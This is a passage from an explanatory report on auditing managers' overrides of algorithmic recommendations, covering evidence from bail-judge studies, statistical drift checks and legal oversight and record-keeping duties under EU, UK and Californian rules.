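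The less successful judges gave more weight to an out-of-state address or a missing telephone number, neither of which was a strong sign of risk. They gave less weight to warnings from court staff that did predict misconduct, such as a report of a threat to a victim. They were also 9.9 percentage points more likely to demand money for release, while the better judges more often required supervision or treatment for addiction.

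The less successful judges also reacted to recent shocks. After a hearing for an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they reduced their release rate by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges hardly changed theirs. A manager might react the same way after one promoted employee fails badly, and a run of rejections would appear in the log over the following weeks.

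In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave less weight to race and other demographic facts, and more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. These explanations are only suggestive because the researchers could not vary what a judge knew.

Background was a poor guide to skill, and experience, gender and politics made no clear difference. Former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but this was the only clear result among eight characteristics. Even if none of the eight mattered, at least one result this strong would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. A company should therefore not use CVs to decide who may override the system's recommendations.

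Past performance was more informative. The correlation between a judge's results in the first and second halves of the period was 0.64 after allowing for noise. Even so, most estimates were too imprecise to reliably measure a particular judge's performance, although the judges averaged hundreds of cases each. A manager who decides 20 promotions a year would need decades to build a comparable record.

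Managers also differ from bail judges in having several legitimate aims at once. A manager who promotes a slightly weaker candidate to keep a team together has not necessarily made a mistake. In the main business parallel, which Angelova and colleagues cite, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers with the highest override rates ended up with worse hires. But override rates did not separate good bail judges from bad ones, so a company should check whether they do among its own managers before treating a high rate as a sign of poor judgement.

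### Companies without random assignment

A retailer cannot assign orders to managers at random, because each manager runs a particular store. Without random assignment, the data may be consistent with almost any conclusion. When Angelova and colleagues ignored the random assignment of cases to judges and used only the most favourable and unfavourable assumptions about jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent.

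Promotions show how quickly the uncertainty grows. Suppose a manager promotes 60 people, of whom 6 fail in the new job. The system would also have promoted 60. Both lists include the same 45 people, 4 of whom failed, and nobody knows how the system's other 15 candidates would have done. The manager's failure rate is 10 per cent. The system's could be anywhere between:

4 ÷ 60 ≈ 7 per cent and 19 ÷ 60 ≈ 32 per cent

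An honest audit would report this range and say that the comparison is undecided.

For stock orders, the retailer can usually avoid the problem, because it can work out what result the recommended order would have had for any product that did not sell out.

Where several people could do the same work, a company can assign it at random. For example, each application for a head-office job could go to a randomly chosen recruiter who is qualified to assess it. The company must record the draw and keep staff from swapping cases, or the difficult applications may soon end up with one recruiter.

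Randomly varying the recommendations, as described earlier and as McLaughlin and Spiess also propose, shows which advice improves results in practice. It identifies the managers with good judgement only if each receives many cases with randomly varied recommendations.

For decisions that allow neither method, a second manager can judge a random sample of accepted and overridden cases without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. If the second manager agrees with 80 per cent of the overrides, the overrides are probably based on information in the case file. If the second manager agrees with them no more often than with randomly chosen alternatives, the auditor has good reason to question the overrides. Agreement is weaker evidence than results, because both managers may share a prejudice.

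### Drift and missing advice

An adaptive system that passes every comparison in January can fail the same comparisons in June, so the auditor should plot the main figures by week and mark the date of each model update. A jump on the day of an update suggests that the new version caused it. A gradual change between updates suggests that the managers' behavior or the market has changed, though continuous learning can also alter recommendations without a new version number.

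Control limits are slow to detect gradual change. If a manager's override rate rises from 12 per cent by half a point a week, it takes 13 weeks to pass the upper limit of 18.2 per cent. A running total of small excesses, known as a cumulative sum or CUSUM, gives an earlier warning:

new total = old total + this week's rate − 13, or zero if the result is negative

The 13 is the normal rate of 12 plus one point of tolerance. In this example, ignoring random variation, the total reaches 0.5 in week 3, 5 in week 6 and 10.5 in week 8. If the retailer investigates at about 10, or five standard deviations, it learns of the change five weeks sooner. The method also detects harmless differences that persist, so each manager needs a suitable normal rate. A second total for falling rates would detect managers who gradually stop checking.

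To find out what has drifted, the auditor can run the current and previous versions of the recommender on the same inputs. If overrides have increased but both versions give the same recommendations, the managers or their circumstances have changed. Comparing live results from last winter's version with those from this summer's would not separate the effects of the update from those of the season.

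Group comparisons also need to be made separately for each version of the system. Suppose the ratio of recommendation rates for two groups was 1.00 under the version used in the first half of the year and 0.76 under the version used in the second. If each group's size and the more successful group's rate were the same in both halves, the annual ratio would be 0.88, which passes the four-fifths test even though the latest version fails it.

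When the system stops giving a type of advice, there are no new entries to inspect, so the auditor has to look for what is missing. For example, a table of recommendation types by month might show that the system proposed a second bake 120 times in March, 40 times in April and never in May. The auditor can then run the March version on May's inputs to see whether a second bake is no longer needed or the system has just stopped recommending it. If the March version would still have recommended it 110 times, the retailer should test second bakes again in some stores.

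### Who should audit, and what should follow

The people who chose the software, maintain it or earn a bonus from its results have reasons to overlook problems, so the auditor should report to someone outside that group. The auditor should also work from the original log, because a supplier's summary may not mention failed updates or missing records. To avoid running many comparisons and reporting only the most striking, the auditor should write down the main comparisons and limits before seeing the data. A second analyst can repeat the calculations.

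An outside auditor may not know local facts, such as that a store is next to a stadium. Managers should be able to correct any resulting errors before the report is final, but not to remove its findings.

In the promotion case, the most urgent task is to help the people who may have lost out. If managers had rejected group B at group A's rate, they would have turned down 10 people instead of 25, so about 15 may have missed a promotion, but the figures don't identify them. A panel that does not know the candidates' groups should reconsider all 25 rejections, along with the 10 in group A. The company should keep posts open or create new ones where it can.

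The company can then choose a remedy that fits the cause. If managers apply different standards, they need a shared one. If they use irrelevant information, the company can tell them which facts predict success and show them how their decisions turned out. Angelova and colleagues suggest similar feedback for judges and propose giving the algorithm the relevant information that the best judges use. If the system learned the bias from past decisions, retraining it on the same log would bring the bias back.

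Ignoring a finding can worsen the company's position. According to National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026), a large gap that an American employer cannot explain may also serve as circumstantial evidence of intentional discrimination. The company should record what it found, what it changed and who was responsible, including cases where it concluded a gap was justified.

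The company should also set a date to check whether the remedy worked. If managers reject 10 of 100 recommendations in each group next year, the estimated gap will be zero, but its 95 per cent range will extend about 8 percentage points either way. That would rule out the old gap of 15 points but not a remaining gap of 5, so the company would need to keep counting for several more rounds.

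## Legal duties to oversee and keep records

A company's legal duty to put people in charge of its software and keep records depends mainly on what the software helps to decide. The duties described here apply when it helps make decisions about a person, such as whether to hire, discipline or lend to them. An order for 45 pots of yoghurt is not a decision about a person, so the retailer is mostly free to choose how to check and log it.

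Some uses are closer to the boundary. A shelf price is the same for everyone, but a price tailored to one customer may count as a decision about that customer. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft chapter of guidance on automated decision-making, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists dynamic pricing among the practices that may significantly affect a person. Ordering software can also be used to manage workers. If head office used the decision log to calculate a skill score for each store manager and based bonuses on the score, employment rules could apply to the ordering system.

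### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. An annex lists the high-risk uses, which include recruitment, promotion, dismissal, monitoring workers' performance and assessing individuals' creditworthiness, but not ordinary stock ordering.

A system that only prepares a decision can be exempt. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this exemption on 19 May 2026. According to the summary in *EU AI Act News* (2026), published by the law firm Mayer Brown, a tool that directs a person to relevant data may be preparatory, but one that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a "decisive role". An adaptive recommender in recruitment would therefore rarely be exempt. Mayer Brown still described the guidelines as a draft on 30 July, so employers should check for a final version.

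The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. An employer that builds its own hiring software is both. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs for at least six months if they are under its control.

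Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case. They must also be able to stop the system.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, in this case the employer. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and suspend it if there is reason to think it may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. It must keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise.

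Six months is a short time to keep records of a decision about someone's career. An employer that keeps the log of a January promotion for only six months will delete it before the employee's first annual appraisal in the new role. The system's purpose may justify keeping promotion records longer, but the Act does not specify how much longer, and data protection law limits how long a company may hold personal data.

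The larger gap is that none of the four articles expressly requires an employer to record whether a recruiter accepted or overrode a recommendation, or why. These logs record the system's operation, so a hiring system could log that it gave an applicant a score of 58 at 10:04 without recording whether a recruiter read the application. The Act does require something similar for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where the logs must identify the people who verified the result. Without a record of what the recruiter did, an employer might struggle to explain the system's role in a decision, and the Act gives many people affected by high-risk systems a right to that explanation.

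Employers have until 2 December 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for the uses in the annex, including employment and credit. According to Mayer Brown, the Act will cover systems already in service by the new deadline only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether retraining counts as such a change, so an employer could argue that a tool it bought in 2026 and has retrained every month since remains outside the rules.

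### Uber and the ban on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for breaching this article and for not telling drivers enough about automated decisions.

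According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low. If ratings stayed low, it closed the account permanently. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022.

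Uber has appealed the fine. The company considers it disproportionate and says that people now take part in these decisions, as Biçer (2026) reported in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*. UK guidance addresses in more detail how much those people would have to do for a decision to stop being solely automated.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

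The UK has replaced the general prohibition with a duty to provide safeguards. Most of the data protection reforms in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Employers may now make many significant decisions by software alone if they inform the people affected about the decision and let them put their case, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. The law firm Mills & Reeve cautions in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) that Uber's process would not necessarily have been legal under the looser UK rules.

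Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 gives criteria. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision while it can still change
- have the authority and discretion to alter it
- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take account of the relevant data

In one of the ICO's examples, an HR manager meets the standard by reviewing clocking-in records before warning an employee about lateness. A factory would not meet it if software set each shift's pay from predicted productivity and nobody reviewed the result.

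Under the draft, organisations should also record how the person was involved. This comes closer than the AI Act to requiring a log of the human response, although the draft does not list the fields to record.

According to the ICO, the reviewer should apply the criteria to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. This is a problem for escalation, because the decisions the system makes alone remain solely automated, however well the company chose the doubtful cases to review. In the earlier example, where a recruiter read only the top 30 of 400 applications, the 370 rejections were also solely automated.

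Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* describes two ways to comply. An employer can acknowledge that its decisions are automated and add the safeguards, or it can make the human review meaningful. If a proper review takes three minutes, reviewing all 400 applications would take 20 hours. If the employer treats the 370 rejections as automated and 20 of those applicants ask for a 15-minute human review, those reviews would take five hours, and reviewing the top 30 would take another hour and a half. Treating the rejections as automated takes less time but relies on rejected applicants to notice errors, and each of them knows only their own result.

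Many employers have not made this choice because they believe a person already decides. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), most of them thought their tools only supported decisions but in practice were using the tools to make decisions without meaningful human involvement. The ICO's own summary is more cautious, saying that "many" employers are "likely" relying on solely automated decisions. The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings cannot show how common the problem is nationally.

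The recruitment findings do cast doubt on what companies report about their own oversight. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. It also notes that just 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digitised personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024, and takes this as a sign that many systems retain some human involvement. The recruitment findings suggest a less reassuring explanation, that companies describe a system as decision support because a person is nominally in charge.

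The guidance may still change. The ICO planned to finish it in summer 2026, but its page *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still presented it as a draft in June, and no final version appears to have followed. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. Mondaq does not expect the code to take effect before 2027.

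### What banks must record about overrides

European banks have had a more demanding rule on overrides since 2014. Some banks use their own models to rate borrowers, and the ratings help determine how much capital those banks must hold against losses. A better rating usually lowers this requirement, so a bank can benefit in the short term when its staff override ratings too generously.

Article 172(3) of the EU Capital Requirements Regulation requires these banks to document when staff may override the model and who may approve it. They must record each override and the person responsible. They must also analyse how the overridden loans perform, including the results for each person who made overrides.

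Suppose a loan officer moves 400 borrowers from the grade a model gave them, in which 2 per cent default each year, to one in which 1 per cent do. If she is right, about 4 will default over the next year, compared with about 8 if the model is right. If 9 default, the model was probably closer to the truth, because 9 or more defaults would occur only about 2 per cent of the time if she were right. With 40 borrowers, the expected numbers would be 0.4 and 0.8, which are too small to judge her by.

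The analysis also lacks outcomes for borrowers who were refused a loan after an officer downgraded them. The rule's existence does not prove that it has improved lending, but it does require the information needed in a decision log to assess overrides: what the person changed, who changed it and what happened afterwards.

The AI Act relies partly on such existing rules. Under Article 26, banks that comply with financial rules on internal governance also fulfil the Act's general monitoring duty, and they keep their AI logs with their other regulatory documents. A bank that rates an individual borrower with its own model may therefore need both an automatic log and a record of any override, while an employer that uses AI to select applicants is expressly required to keep only the log.

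### California's law on discipline and dismissal

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The act covers software that uses statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation about people (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026).

If an employer relies "primarily" on the output, a person must corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer must give the employee a separate written notice that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated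 the result. On request, the employer must also describe the employee's data that the system used.

The law does not require the check to be independent of the system. Suppose a faulty clock records an employee as late nine times. A manager who opens the clock's records will find nine late arrivals and may believe she has confirmed the software's recommendation. She does not have to ask the employee's supervisor, who could tell her that the clock is wrong.

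SB 947 does not define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out, so an employer might claim that the software was only one of several factors. But once someone shows that the employer used such a system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. SB 947 sets no period for keeping records, but an employer without a record of the reviewer's work would struggle to prove either point. Separate California civil rights regulations, which took effect in October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

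The civil penalty is 500 dollars per violation. If a proper check takes two hours at 60 dollars an hour, it costs 120 dollars. An employer that expected to be caught once in ten cases would face an average penalty of 50 dollars for each check it skipped, so the penalty alone would not deter it. The law also allows claims for punitive damages and legal fees, which are probably a stronger deterrent.

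SB 947 does not cover hiring or promotion. Those were part of a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 covers both. It prohibits discriminatory uses of AI and requires employers to give notice, but does not require a person to check each decision. A handful of other states are preparing laws similar to California's, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026).

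### Do the duties reward paperwork?

The table compares what the main rules require companies to record.

| Rule | Decisions covered | Record of the system's operation | Record of the human response |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Hiring, managing workers, credit for individuals | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Not expressly required for these uses |
| UK data protection law | Significant decisions about people | No specific log in the rules on automated decisions | How the person was involved, under the draft guidance |
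| EU Capital Requirements Regulation | Credit ratings from a bank's own models | Rating history | Each override, the person responsible and later performance |
| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | None specified | None specified, but the employer may have to prove that a person corroborated the output |

Critics object that a company can satisfy these rules without improving any decisions. Green's argument that required human review can make a flawed algorithm look safe applies here too. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Walter, an interviewee, complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

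An employer could give its recruiters an hour's training, warn them about automation bias and authorise them to override the system's ranking, yet each recruiter could still approve the ranking after four seconds. The employer would have certificates, a written policy and complete system logs to show an inspector, but these records would include the time each recruiter spent only if the employer had chosen to record viewing times. The warning might not help much, since a similar warning did not stop biased advice from shifting choices in the European Commission's experiment with recruiters and lenders.

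Rules can also create work with little benefit. California's governor vetoed the 2025 bill partly because it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). An employee who receives notices about a dozen harmless programs may not read the one about the program that rates her performance.

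A legal duty to oversee software or keep records can help the person affected even if the employer complies reluctantly. A dismissed worker in California does not need access to the software's code to make the employer account for its use. A named overseer with legal authority also has grounds to ask for more time or better information, which a recruiter who just clicks "approve" may not feel able to do. If an employer claims that a person reviewed 370 rejections but can't produce any notes or changed decisions, a regulator has good reason to doubt the claim.

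The duties would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone if they also covered results, as the banking rule does. Employers could not copy that rule exactly because of missing outcomes, but they could record each response and the reason for it, and report how many deliberately planted errors their reviewers catch. None of the four rules in the table requires employers to measure that catch rate.
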